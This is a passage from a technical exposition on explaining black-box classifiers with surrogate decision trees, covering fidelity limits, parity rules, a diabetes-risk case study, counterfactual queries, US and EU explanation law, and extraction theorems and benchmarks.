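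Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest looking at a range of neighbourhood sizes instead of trusting one. In a toy example, they fitted 500 local surrogates at each size, each on a fresh sample of 200 points. As the neighbourhood grew, the surrogates' accuracy varied slightly more between samples.

A local surrogate, like a global tree, fits all the inputs together. But a user typically sees the result as a list with one weight per input, and reads it like any other single-factor explanation. The list also applies only near one case. Using a small tree instead of a weighted sum can show combinations of inputs, but still only near that case.

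### Two facts that cancel out

Looking at factors one at a time can miss a rule completely. Suppose a government office pays a benefit to couples in which exactly one partner has a job. Each partner has a job half the time, independently of the other, so the four kinds of couple are equally common, and the office pays two of them.

The office pays half of the couples whose first partner has a job, namely those whose second partner doesn't, and half of the couples whose first partner has no job, namely those whose second partner does. The average effect of each partner's job is therefore zero, and both partial dependence curves are flat at 50%. An analyst who looked only at these curves would wrongly conclude that the office ignores employment, even though its decisions depend only on employment.

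Some other single-factor methods, such as importance scores based on shuffling, do better. If the analyst shuffles the first partner's job status among the couples, half the decisions change, so the score correctly shows that the input matters. But a benefit for couples in which both partners work or neither does would have exactly the same importance scores and flat curves, even though it would make the opposite decision about every couple. An analyst using only these methods couldn't tell the two benefits apart.

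Shapley values do differ between the two benefits, but they are hard to turn into a rule. Each partner's job status contributes +25 points if the couple receives the payment and −25 if they don't. Having a job can therefore make a positive contribution in one couple and a negative one in another, and the average over all couples is zero again. A local surrogate has a similar problem. If only the first partner works, the surrogate shows that the first partner's job helps and that a job for the second would hurt. If only the second partner works, it shows the reverse.

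A tree with four leaves reproduces the rule with 100% fidelity. It splits first on whether the first partner has a job, then splits both branches on whether the second partner does. The leaves where exactly one partner has a job are labeled "pay".

The usual programs may not find this tree because they choose each question by how much it reduces the Gini impurity. The impurity starts at 0.5 here, since half of all couples get the payment. Splitting on either partner's job produces two groups in which half the couples still get the payment, so the impurity stays at 0.5 and the gain is zero. Bastani and colleagues designed their procedure to stop when the best available gain is zero, so with unlimited probes it would return a single leaf that is correct for half of all couples. If it split on either question anyway, the other question would then separate the answers perfectly.

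With a finite sample of probes, the gains are never exactly zero, but this doesn't help much. Suppose the form has 18 other yes-or-no boxes that the office ignores. All 20 inputs then have small gains by chance, and the probability that one of the two that matter has the largest gain is only 1 in 10.

A solver that searches over whole trees will find the four leaves, because it doesn't evaluate the first question by itself. An analyst who makes up the probes can also avoid the problem by upsetting the balance. If 70% of the first partners in the probes have jobs, the office pays 30% of the couples whose second partner works and 70% of the others. The question about the second partner then has a gain of 0.08, and a greedy program will choose it. In real data, factors seldom cancel so precisely. Partial cancellation is more likely, and a greedy program may then choose the important question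 only after it has used up most of its leaves.

### A subgroup in the diabetes data

Bastani and colleagues found such a combination in the tree they extracted from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. The forest classified patients as high or low risk using their diagnoses, medications and demographic details.

One part of the tree applied only to patients over 50 with high cholesterol. It branched on several diagnoses that seemed unrelated to diabetes, including a fungal infection of the nails. The tree classified patients who had any of these diagnoses as low risk and patients who had none as high risk.

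A physician who looked at the tree knew of no connection between these diagnoses and diabetes, but suggested a plausible reason for the pattern. A patient with a nail infection on file has probably seen a doctor in the past year, and the doctor may have recommended steps that lower the risk of diabetes. Patients with no such record may not have seen a doctor and may not know about the danger. When the researchers checked this explanation against the data, they found that among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous visits had a significantly higher risk than those with one, although one would expect people who go to the doctor to be sicker.

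The pattern could harm patients if a clinic used the forest to decide whom to help. The patients it moved to low risk are over 50 and have high cholesterol, so many of them need preventive care. If their risk is lower because a doctor is already treating them, withdrawing the treatment based on the forest's prediction would be a mistake.

The forest's importance scores did not reveal this. The researchers used *relative influence*, which adds up how much the questions about each input improve the fit of the forest's trees. None of the diagnoses in that part of the extracted tree was among the 40 inputs with the highest scores. An average over all patients can hide such an effect. For example, the correlation between abdominal pain and high risk was 0.008 across all patients, but −0.098 among patients over 50 with high cholesterol.

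This is good evidence that a tree can help people find something that an importance ranking misses. The researchers confirmed that the effect was present in both the forest and the patient data, not only in the extracted tree. They also saw a similar pattern in a tree extracted from a second forest, trained on another healthcare provider's patients.

But relative influence is a weak baseline here, because it gives one number per input for the whole population. Bastani and colleagues didn't compare their tree with Shapley values for individual patients. For a 60-year-old with high cholesterol and a nail infection, the Shapley value of the infection would probably be negative, and an analyst who grouped such patients together might have noticed the pattern. The analyst would first have had to think of grouping patients by age and cholesterol, whereas the tree already grouped them that way.

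The forest was also a poor predictor, with an F1 score of only 0.24. This score combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect model scores 1. The forest's poor predictions are a reason for caution about any medical conclusions, though they don't make the tree a worse description of the forest.

The researchers found a second combination involving age. Diabetes risk usually rises with age, but among patients under 48 with high cholesterol, the model assigned higher risk to the younger ones. The researchers suggest that high cholesterol may be a stronger warning sign in a young person because it is unusual, or that doctors may press older patients harder to take precautions. An importance score for age can't show this reversal. A partial dependence curve can change direction, but it averages over everyone under 48, including those with normal cholesterol, which could hide the reversal.

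Comparing the trees from the two providers also revealed differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses. At the second provider, 10% of patients had a diagnosis of impaired fasting glucose, and the forest used it, whereas only 1% had that diagnosis at the first, and it never appeared in the explanations. This is useful to know before moving a model between hospitals, but importance scores for the two forests would probably have revealed it too.

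### What direct questions do better

An analyst can answer a changed-factor question by querying the black box directly, without a surrogate whose fidelity would need checking. If the refused applicant wants to know what income would be enough, the analyst submits the same application with an income of 100, sees that the lender approves it, and then keeps halving the gap between the highest refused income and the lowest approved one. Seven queries locate the threshold to within one unit, provided the decision changes only once over that range.

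An answer read off a tree is less reliable. Consider an applicant with income 40 and debt 60. The lender refuses this applicant, and so does the one-question tree, which asks whether income is above 50. According to the tree, an income of 51 would be enough, but the lender would refuse this applicant at any income up to 60. Someone who applied again with 55 would therefore get a second refusal. *ReasonX*, whose software answers such questions by reasoning over a tree, treats the answers as applying to the black box only if the tree's fidelity is high enough. It also recommends attaching a fidelity to each leaf, the estimated chance that the black box gives the same answer there. In the one-question tree, that figure is 75% for both leaves, so one answer in four would be wrong.

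When several inputs can change at once, there are many possible counterfactuals and the analyst needs a way to choose. Wachter and colleagues, who introduced these explanations to machine learning in 2017, proposed looking for the smallest change that produces the desired answer. *ReasonX* gives their formula as

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is the changed version, y′ is the desired answer, and d is the distance between x and x′. A large λ makes the first term large whenever the black box's answer to x′ differs from y′, so the search returns the closest x′ that gets the desired answer.

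The result depends on how the analyst measures distance. For the applicant with income 60 and debt 70, the nearest approval by straight-line distance is just past the point where both equal 65, so the advice would be to earn a little over 5 more and owe a little over 5 less. If the analyst prefers to change as few inputs as possible, the advice would be to change either income or debt by a little over 10. The analyst can also add constraints, such as ruling out any decrease in age.

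*ReasonX* calls these explanations "contrastive" rather than "counterfactual" because in statistics a counterfactual is a claim about cause and effect. A query shows how the lender would respond to a different application form, but an applicant who pays off a debt from savings may also change other entries on the form that the query left the same.

Querying the system directly also catches factors that a small tree leaves out because they affect few people. Suppose the lender also refuses everyone with a past bankruptcy, and that 1% of applicants have one, regardless of income and debt. About half of them would have been refused anyway, so a split on bankruptcy could raise a tree's fidelity by at most about half a percentage point. A third leaf used for income and debt raises it by about eight points, so small trees will leave bankruptcy out. But for an applicant with income 90, debt 10 and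 a bankruptcy, the bankruptcy is the only reason for the refusal, and one query with it removed would reveal this.

Changing one factor at a time fails when an applicant has two separate problems. If someone has income 40, debt 60 and a bankruptcy, the lender will still refuse if only the bankruptcy is removed or only the income rises, so neither factor appears to matter. The analyst has to change both together, and with dozens of inputs there are many pairs to try. A tree large enough to include both questions would show that either problem leads to refusal.

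### Principal reasons in US credit law

US and EU law both require some companies to explain automated decisions, but they require different kinds of explanation. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to receive them. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must disclose the principal reasons, and more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

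This is a duty to give a short list of single factors. Under the commentary, the lender may choose them in several ways. One is to compare the refused applicant with applicants who only just passed and pick the factors on which the refused applicant did worst. In the running example, applicants who only just pass have incomes barely above their debts, and both average about 50. The applicant with income 60 and debt 70 is 10 better than average on income and 20 worse on debt, so the principal reason is debt.

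A surrogate is a poor source for such a list. The one-question tree sends this applicant to a leaf marked "approve", so it gives no reason for the refusal. The best three-leaf tree, with thresholds of 33.3 for income and 66.7 for debt, gives this applicant the right reason, but it still sends one in nine refused applicants to its "approve" leaf. Other applicants get the right decision with an incomplete reason. For example, the tree declines someone with income 30 and debt 90 because of income, without checking debt, although debt counted for twice as much by the commentary's method.

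A small tree would probably also omit rare factors, even when one of them decides an application. Under the commentary, a lender that automatically refuses someone because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, must disclose that fact.

A lender could use a tree to propose reasons, then check each one by changing that factor and querying its own system again. The CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) came close to requiring something like this. It noted that explanations fitted after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must still be able to validate their accuracy. It also said lenders can't use the excuse that a model is too complicated to understand. A later CFPB circular added that lenders can't tick a reason on the official sample form unless it accurately describes why they refused.

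Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The National Consumer Law Center points out in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the withdrawal notice didn't dispute what any of the documents said. The agency's stated policy was to stop issuing guidance in general.

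The duty to give reasons seems to have survived. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule that changed other parts of the regulation. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page describes the rule's main effects, including an end to liability for neutral policies that have unequal effects on different groups, but mentions no change to this duty. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, in the version that took effect on July 21, 2026, still contains the section on notifying applicants. So lenders must still give accurate reasons, but they no longer have official guidance that specifically addresses approximate explanations.

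States can require more. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), a Colorado law will require banks, from January 1, 2027, to show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them a loan and to give them a way to correct mistakes. A surrogate tree can't satisfy the disclosure requirement because it deliberately leaves out many of the inputs.

### The logic involved, in European law

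Article 15(1)(h) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation creates the duty to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars disagreed about whether the duty covered individual cases until February 2025, when the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised a right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically assessed her creditworthiness and found it insufficient. When she asked how, the company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. It argued that telling her more would reveal a trade secret.

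The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Under the ruling, a company can't comply just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The explanation is meant to let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

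A small tree has some appeal by this standard because it is shorter than a formula, most people can follow it, and it describes a procedure. But that procedure is not the one "actually applied". The tree tests different conditions from the system, and for some people it gives the wrong result. If the lender refused an applicant whose path through the tree ends at "approve", that applicant would be in much the same position as the Austrian customer, with an explanation that contradicts the decision. The Court said that if the real assessment differed from the result the company had sent her, the company had to explain the procedure behind the real one.

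The Court didn't mention surrogate models in its judgment, so it remains open whether one could ever be enough. It did say that, for credit profiling of this kind, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a company can produce by querying its own system, without fitting a tree. A company that wants to use a surrogate would be safer offering it as an overview, stating its fidelity, and adding exact counterfactuals for the person's own case.

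The Court also held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule generally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court found this incompatible with the regulation. The authority has a use for a surrogate that the individual doesn't. If it can query the system, it can extract a tree, look for decisions that don't fit the company's account, and check those cases against the system itself.

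## What can be proved about such approximations

An analyst can only estimate a tree's true fidelity from how often the tree and the black box agree on a sample. Probability theory limits how far off this estimate is likely to be, whatever system is inside the black box.

### What a fidelity score guarantees

Suppose the analyst draws n new probes independently from the distribution P, and the tree and the black box agree on a share p̂ of them. Let p be the true fidelity on P. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

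$$\Pr\bigl[\,|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\,\bigr] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to equal 0.05. Solving for ε with n = 1,000 gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.689}{2000}} \approx 0.043$$

With 1,000 probes, an analyst can estimate fidelity to within about 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the one-question tree agrees with the lender on 750 of 1,000 new applicants, the analyst can be 95% confident that its fidelity is between 70.7% and 79.3%. Getting within one point takes about 18,400 probes. These numbers don't depend on how many inputs the system has.

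Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, so its bound is often looser than necessary. If the tree and the black box agree on all 1,000 probes, a direct calculation shows with 95% confidence that fidelity is at least 99.7%, because a tree with lower fidelity would have less than a 5% chance of agreeing on every probe.

The guarantee doesn't apply to probes that the analyst used to build the tree. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) proves that for any black box and any finite data set, some decision tree matches the black box on every case in the set. Perfect agreement on those cases therefore doesn't show how well the tree matches the black box on others. Choosing among trees also weakens the guarantee. If the analyst tests 20 trees on the same 1,000 probes and reports the best score, the margin grows to 5.8 points because it has to hold for all 20 trees at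 once.

The guarantee also covers only the distribution P, though the analyst can sometimes extend it to part of the population. In the even spread of applicants, a fifth have incomes between 40 and 60. If a tree disagrees with the lender on 1% of all applicants, it disagrees on at most 5% of that group, even if every disagreement falls there. This limit is weaker for smaller groups.

### What more probes can fix

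Bastani and colleagues' convergence theorem is about the tree itself, not the score. Let T* be the tree that their greedy procedure would build with unlimited probes, and T̂ the tree it builds with n probes per question. The theorem says that for any ε and δ above zero, there is an n large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}\bigl[\,\hat T(x) = T^*(x)\,\bigr] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

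With enough probes the extracted tree gets close to T*, but T* can be a poor match for the black box f, which doesn't appear in this inequality. For example, a three-leaf tree that a greedy program builds for the lender can't exceed 81.25% fidelity, however many probes the analyst submits.

The proof follows inputs down the tree. A threshold estimated from a finite sample is slightly off, so some inputs take the wrong branch. More probes move the threshold closer to its exact value and fewer inputs go astray. Eventually each leaf of T̂ receives almost the same inputs as the matching leaf of T*, and gives the same answer. Bastani and colleagues make three assumptions:

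- P has a continuous, bounded density over a limited range, so that a small error in a threshold can't misdirect a large share of inputs. Bell curves have no end points, so the researchers suggest cutting off the tails.
- Each node has a single best question, and each leaf has a single most common answer.
- The tree is complete, meaning that every path has the same number of questions. They add this to simplify the proof.

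The lender violates the second assumption because the best income question and the best debt question are exactly tied, so more probes never settle the choice between them. The two possible one-question trees each have a fidelity of 75%, but they give the same decision for only half of all applicants.

Bastani and colleagues reasonably consider exact ties very unlikely in practice, but near-ties are also a problem, because telling apart two questions whose gains differ by 0.001 takes on the order of a million probes. The theorem gives no estimate of how large n has to be, and their own test suggests that convergence can be slow. They extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest and compared them in pairs, counting how many questions in the same position had the same input and threshold. With 2,000 probes per question, 52% matched, rising to 67% with 20,000. Born-again trees matched much less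 often, at 22% and 25%.

*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) calls the theorem's assumptions strong. It also notes that the analyst has to choose the tree's depth in advance, and that the theorem doesn't give the depth needed for a good approximation.

### How many leaves the lender's rule needs

For the lender, a short calculation gives the required tree size. Dividing incomes and debts by 100 makes the applicants fill a square with sides of 1. The tree splits incomes into m equal bands and tests debt once in each, using the band's midpoint as the threshold. Each band has one "approve" leaf and one "decline" leaf, so the tree has 2m leaves.

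Within a band, the lender's boundary is a diagonal line, and the tree's boundary is a flat line that crosses it halfway. The two disagree in the triangles between these lines. Each triangle has two sides of length 1/(2m) at a right angle, so its area is 1/(8m²). With two triangles in each of m bands, the total disagreement is

$$m \times 2 \times \frac{1}{8m^2} = \frac{1}{4m}$$

One band gives an error of 25% and two bands give 12.5%, the same as the best trees with two and four leaves. For a fidelity of 99%, 1/(4m) must be 0.01, so the tree has m = 25 bands and 50 leaves. A fidelity of 99.9% takes 500 leaves. The rule "approve if income exceeds debt" fits on one line, but to recover it from the 50-leaf tree, a reader would have to notice that the 25 debt thresholds rise in step with income.

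No other tree with 2m leaves and one input per question does better. Each leaf is a rectangle, so if it contains a stretch of the diagonal of width w, it contains the w-by-w square around that stretch. The lender approves half of this square and declines the other half, but the leaf gives only one answer, so it is wrong on an area of at least w²/2. The widths add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. A tree with L leaves therefore disagrees with the lender on at least 1/(2L) of applicants, which is 1/(4m) when L is 2m.

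When a decision depends on more inputs, reducing the disagreement takes more leaves. If the lender compared income with the sum of two debts, its decision boundary would be a surface instead of a line. The analyst would then need about four times as many leaves to halve the disagreement, rather than twice as many as under the original rule.

### Close calls and the choice of distribution

The 50-leaf tree makes mistakes only on applications where income and debt differ by less than 2 on the original scale, so its accuracy depends on how often the lender receives them. The tree would be right about everyone if the lender received none, but could be almost worthless if it received only these.

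An example with 10,000 pairs of applicants, spaced evenly along the diagonal, shows why. In one pair, the first applicant has an income of 30.001 and a debt of 30, and the second has the same figures swapped. The lender approves one applicant in each pair and declines the other. A question about a single input can separate at most one pair, so a tree with 50 leaves, which has 49 questions, can separate at most 49. The tree gives both applicants in every other pair the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. Its fidelity on these applicants is at most 50.2%.

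Bressan and colleagues prove a general result about this kind of failure. They take a fixed rule and a fixed set of allowed questions, and ask how deep a tree has to be to match the rule. If the set of questions is simple enough, as thresholds on single inputs are, exactly one of three statements is true:

- Under some distribution, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the rule.
- Under every distribution, some tree gets as close as anyone likes, but no limit on depth that depends only on the desired accuracy works for all distributions.
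- A single fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

The lender's rule with single-input questions is an example of the middle case, because one can always construct a distribution with more pairs packed closer together. A fixed depth is enough if no applicant falls within a fixed distance of the diagonal. A fixed depth is also enough if the tree may ask "is income minus debt above zero?", since that question decides every application.

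The theorem rules out intermediate cases, in which the required depth rises slowly with the desired accuracy under every distribution. Its proof depends on whether trees of some fixed depth can do better than random guessing by a fixed margin under every distribution. If they can, a majority vote among a limited number of such trees will classify every case in a finite sample correctly, and one larger tree can compute the vote by applying all their tests in turn.

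Bressan and colleagues prove that a tree of fixed depth exists, but it may still be far too large for a person to read. They don't address how to find the tree or how many queries the search would take.

### Rules that defeat every small tree

With the lender's rule and evenly spread applicants, adding leaves steadily improves the approximation, but this isn't true for *parity* rules. A parity rule has n yes-or-no inputs and approves a case if the number of yeses is odd. The benefit for couples with exactly one working partner is a parity rule with n = 2.

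Some systems with n yes/no inputs reverse their decision whenever any one input changes. A decision tree that reproduces such a system exactly must test every input on every path, because a leaf reached without testing one of them would cover as many approvals as refusals. The tree therefore needs 2ⁿ leaves, which is 1,024 for 10 inputs and more than a million for 20.

Some systems can't be approximated well by a small decision tree. One example is a system that computes parity, meaning it outputs whether an odd number of its yes/no inputs are "yes". A tree that reproduces parity exactly must test every input on every path, so with 20 inputs it needs 2^20 leaves, or about a million. A much smaller tree does barely better than guessing. If all combinations of inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached without testing every input is right exactly half the time. A tree with 1,000 leaves therefore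 can't have a fidelity (the share of cases where it agrees with the system) above 50.05%.

Few institutions are likely to decide by parity, but exact trees for ordinary scorecards can also be enormous. If a lender approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions, an exact tree with one condition per question has 352,716 leaves. Smaller trees can approximate this rule, and a single m-of-n question of the kind TREPAN uses can express it exactly.

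Another remedy is to let branches rejoin, which turns the tree into a *decision diagram*. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* gives parity-like patterns and counting rules as cases where diagrams are far smaller than trees. A diagram for parity with 20 inputs needs only 39 question nodes, because each input after the first needs just two, one for an odd number of yeses so far and one for an even number.

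### Exact copies of a forest

An analyst who can see inside the black box can sometimes build a tree that matches it on every possible input, so the probing distribution no longer matters. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) shows how to find the smallest such tree for random forests and similar models.

The thresholds in a forest's trees cut the space of inputs into boxes, and the forest gives the same answer everywhere inside a box. Let Φ(R) be the depth of the shallowest exact tree for a region R made of these boxes. If the forest gives one answer throughout R, then Φ(R) = 0. Otherwise,

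$$\Phi(R) = \min_{\text{splits of } R} \bigl[\,1 + \max\{\Phi(R_{\text{left}}),\, \Phi(R_{\text{right}})\}\,\bigr]$$

The program tries splitting the region at each available threshold, solves the two smaller regions in the same way, and stores each result for reuse. The number of regions grows very quickly. Eight inputs with five thresholds each give about 38 billion regions, so the program uses bounds to skip most of them.

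Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, and that even checking whether a given tree matches a forest everywhere is NP-hard. Estimating fidelity to within a few points takes much less computation than proving that it is exactly 100%.

The tests used forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each. The table gives the total number of leaves in the forest and in the smallest exact tree, averaged over ten runs.

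| Data set | Leaves in the whole forest | Leaves in the smallest exact tree |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 890.1 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 46.7 | 37.1 |
| FICO (credit) | 47.3 | 39.2 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 42.6 | 11.9 |
| Pima diabetes | 53.7 | 169.7 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 214.6 |
| Average | 51.2 | 227.1 |

On three of the six data sets, the single tree is smaller than the forest. On the other three it is much larger, and few people could follow a tree with 890 leaves. These forests were also very small compared with the forests of hundreds of trees that are common. The breast cancer trees took an average of 23 minutes to compute, and the others took less than 20 seconds. A faster version of the method still guarantees an exact match but not the smallest tree. It took about a second on the breast cancer data, and its trees had 20% more leaves on average across the six data sets.

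Much of an exact tree's size comes from combinations of inputs that no training case has, such as a patient who is both male and pregnant. Vidal and colleagues removed every question that had training cases on only one side. In exact trees of minimal depth, this cut the average number of leaves from 567 to 33. Average accuracy fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%, but a pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest, and the accuracy figures don't show how often the two disagree.

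More recent work shrinks the forest instead of replacing it with one tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes a method by Emine and colleagues (2025) that keeps fewer trees, changes their weights, and preserves every prediction. Yajima and Matsui (2026) preserve predictions only on inputs that resemble real data, and Akkerman and colleagues (2026) also exclude inputs for which the forest's prediction is uncertain. Limiting the guarantee allows more compression, but it can leave out unusual applicants and close calls, which are often the cases an auditor would want to check.

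### Recovering a hidden tree

If the black box is itself a decision tree that tests one input per question, a surrogate tree can match it with 100% fidelity, and an analyst may be able to recover that tree from queries alone.

A decision tree is easiest to reconstruct from queries when each leaf returns a different score. The analyst submits one probe, then finds the edges of its leaf by varying one input at a time, repeatedly halving the gap between a value that leaves the score unchanged and one that changes it. A probe just past an edge lands in another leaf, and the analyst repeats the process until the leaves found cover the whole input space. For a tree with 20 leaves and five inputs, each ranging from 0 to 100, finding every edge to within 0.1 takes about 2,000 queries (20 leaves × 5 inputs × 2 edges × 10 halvings).

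Proving that a simple model matches the black box exactly is harder when the black box returns only decisions, because neighbouring leaves of a decision tree can give the same answer and a small leaf is easy to miss. If one applicant in 10,000 reaches a leaf, 1,000 random probes have about a 90% chance of missing it. The analyst can then show that any remaining disagreement is rare, but not that there is none.

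### What greedy programs can guarantee

Ordinary greedy programs may fail to find a small exact tree even when one exists. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2020), in *Provable guarantees for decision tree induction*, give an example with n inputs where a tree with four leaves is exact, but a greedy program may build a tree whose size grows in proportion to 2ⁿ before it does better than chance. The problem is the same as in the earlier couples' benefit example, where no single question reduces impurity. Blanc and colleagues show that changing the impurity measure doesn't help. Earlier work had proved that greedy programs do find an exact tree of the smallest possible size for some restricted classes of rules.

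Skewing the probes can break the tie in the couples' example, but it does not work in every case. *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting* (2021) shows that greedy programs can fail even after small random changes to the input probabilities (the "smoothed setting").

Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019), in *Top-down induction of decision trees*, prove a guarantee for a different greedy procedure. If the black box is a tree with s leaves and all combinations of yes-or-no inputs are equally likely, the procedure reaches an error of ε with a tree of size at most

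$$s^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon)\,\log(1/\varepsilon))}$$

For some black boxes, the procedure provably builds a tree of size roughly s to the power log s. For a hidden tree with 16 leaves, 16 to the power log₂ 16 is 65,536, though the constants in the theorem could make the actual size larger or smaller. This is much smaller than 2ⁿ when there are many inputs, but it is far from guaranteeing a readable tree.

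*Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (2020) points out two limits of this result. The first is that the procedure has to choose its own queries, which makes it impractical for people who only have a file of data. This doesn't prevent decompilation, because an analyst with a black box can choose queries freely. The second, more serious limit is that the black box must itself be a small tree.

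The "higher-order" criterion scores a question by how much it reduces *noise sensitivity*, the chance that randomly redrawing a few of the inputs changes the decision. In the couples' benefit example with 18 irrelevant boxes on the form, redrawing each box with a probability of 10% changes the decision for 9.5% of couples. If the first partner's job status is held fixed, the decision changes for only 5%. Asking about that status therefore reduces the sensitivity by 4.5 percentage points, while asking about an irrelevant box doesn't reduce it at all. A greedy program using this score would start with one of the two questions that matter.

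### Trees too large to write out

A tree with a million leaves can have paths of only 20 questions. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, use this fact to explain individual decisions with an *implicit tree*, which nobody builds in full. To explain a case x, their algorithm:

1. Queries the black box to estimate how much each possible question would reduce noise sensitivity, and picks the best.
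2. Follows the branch that x takes.
3. Repeats this among inputs that share x's answers so far, until the path reaches a set length.
4. Submits random inputs that share those answers, to check that the black box nearly always gives them the same decision as x.

The questions on the path give a *certificate*, a set C of x's inputs that almost determines the decision. For a random input y, a certificate has to satisfy

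$$\Pr_{y}\bigl[\,f(y) \ne f(x) \mid y_C = x_C\,\bigr] \le \varepsilon$$

For any couple applying for the benefit, the two partners' job statuses are a certificate, because the other 18 boxes make no difference. An existing method called anchors adds whichever input most increases certainty. But neither job status increases certainty by itself, so the method may include all 18 irrelevant boxes.

Every certificate comes from the same tree, so explanations of different cases are consistent with one another. An analyst can also write out the first few layers, or everything below a particular node, to see part of the system's overall logic, but still can't read the whole tree.

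Blanc and colleagues prove that if small certificates exist on average, then for most cases their algorithm finds certificates whose size doesn't depend on the number of inputs. But the limit on that size is very large. One step of the proof bounds the depth of the tree by a constant times C²/ε⁹, where C now stands for the average size of the smallest exact certificate. With C = 2 and ε = 0.1, this is 4 billion times the constant. Actual certificates may be much shorter, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they'll be short enough to read. It also assumes yes-or-no inputs with all combinations equally likely, which rules out most real populations. It doesn't help with parity over many inputs, because any useful certificate has to include all of them.

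Lange (2025), in *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers by Implicitly Learning Decision Trees*, extends the approach to counterfactuals. Her algorithm finds the nearest input with a different decision in time

$$S(f)^{O(\Delta)} \cdot \log d$$

Here d is the number of inputs, Δ is how many of them have to change, and S(f) measures how easily changing a single input can reverse a decision. Doubling the number of inputs adds very little time, but each extra input that has to change multiplies the time. Finding changes that would reverse the decision therefore takes much longer for an applicant with two separate problems, such as a bankruptcy and a low income, than for an applicant with one. Lange also proves a lower bound of nearly the same form, so no algorithm can do much better in general.

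## How closely small trees match in benchmark comparisons

How well a readable tree will match a model trained on real data depends on how complicated that model is. Researchers can't work this out from theory, so they measure the match by experiment, usually on public data sets.

### Four data sets from the 1990s

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems. Two were diagnosing heart disease in 303 patients and predicting the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes. The other two were finding promoters, the stretches of DNA that mark where a cell starts to read a gene (468 examples), and finding stretches of DNA that code for proteins (20,000 examples). For each problem, they trained neural networks and extracted trees with at most 15 questions from them. For comparison, they fitted ordinary trees to the real outcomes with C4.5, a standard program at the time. They split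 each data set into ten parts (four for the protein data) and tested on each part in turn after training on the rest.

| Data set | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | Extracted tree's accuracy | Extracted tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
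| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The fidelities look high, but two models that are usually right will usually agree, even if neither has anything to do with the other. If a network with accuracy a and a tree with accuracy b made their mistakes independently on a yes-or-no question, the share of cases on which they agreed would be

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

The first term covers the cases that both models get right, and the second covers the cases that both get wrong. For heart disease the formula gives 72%, so a fidelity of 94.1% means that the tree reproduces much of the network's distinctive behavior. For promoters it gives 80.5%, not far below the actual fidelity of 85.7%, and the tree agreed with the real outcomes slightly more often than with its network. Real mistakes aren't independent, because models tend to get the same hard cases wrong, so two unrelated models would probably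 agree more often than the formula suggests.

### How a copy can beat a tree learned from the data

On heart disease, the extracted tree classified 81.8% of patients correctly, while the tree that C4.5 learned from the real diagnoses classified only 71.0% correctly. This seems odd, because the extracted tree was learned from a network's answers, some of which were wrong.

Real outcomes are noisy, and a small tree has few cases with which to average that noise out. Suppose 11 training patients reach a leaf, and 60% of all patients like them have heart disease. The best prediction at that leaf is "disease", but in about a quarter of samples that size, most of the patients happen to be healthy, and the leaf makes the wrong prediction. The network learns how the inputs relate to the disease from all 270 or so training patients. If it is right about this group, it labels all 11 "disease", and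 a leaf fitted to those labels predicts "disease" too. TREPAN can also generate more patients like them, which C4.5 can't do.

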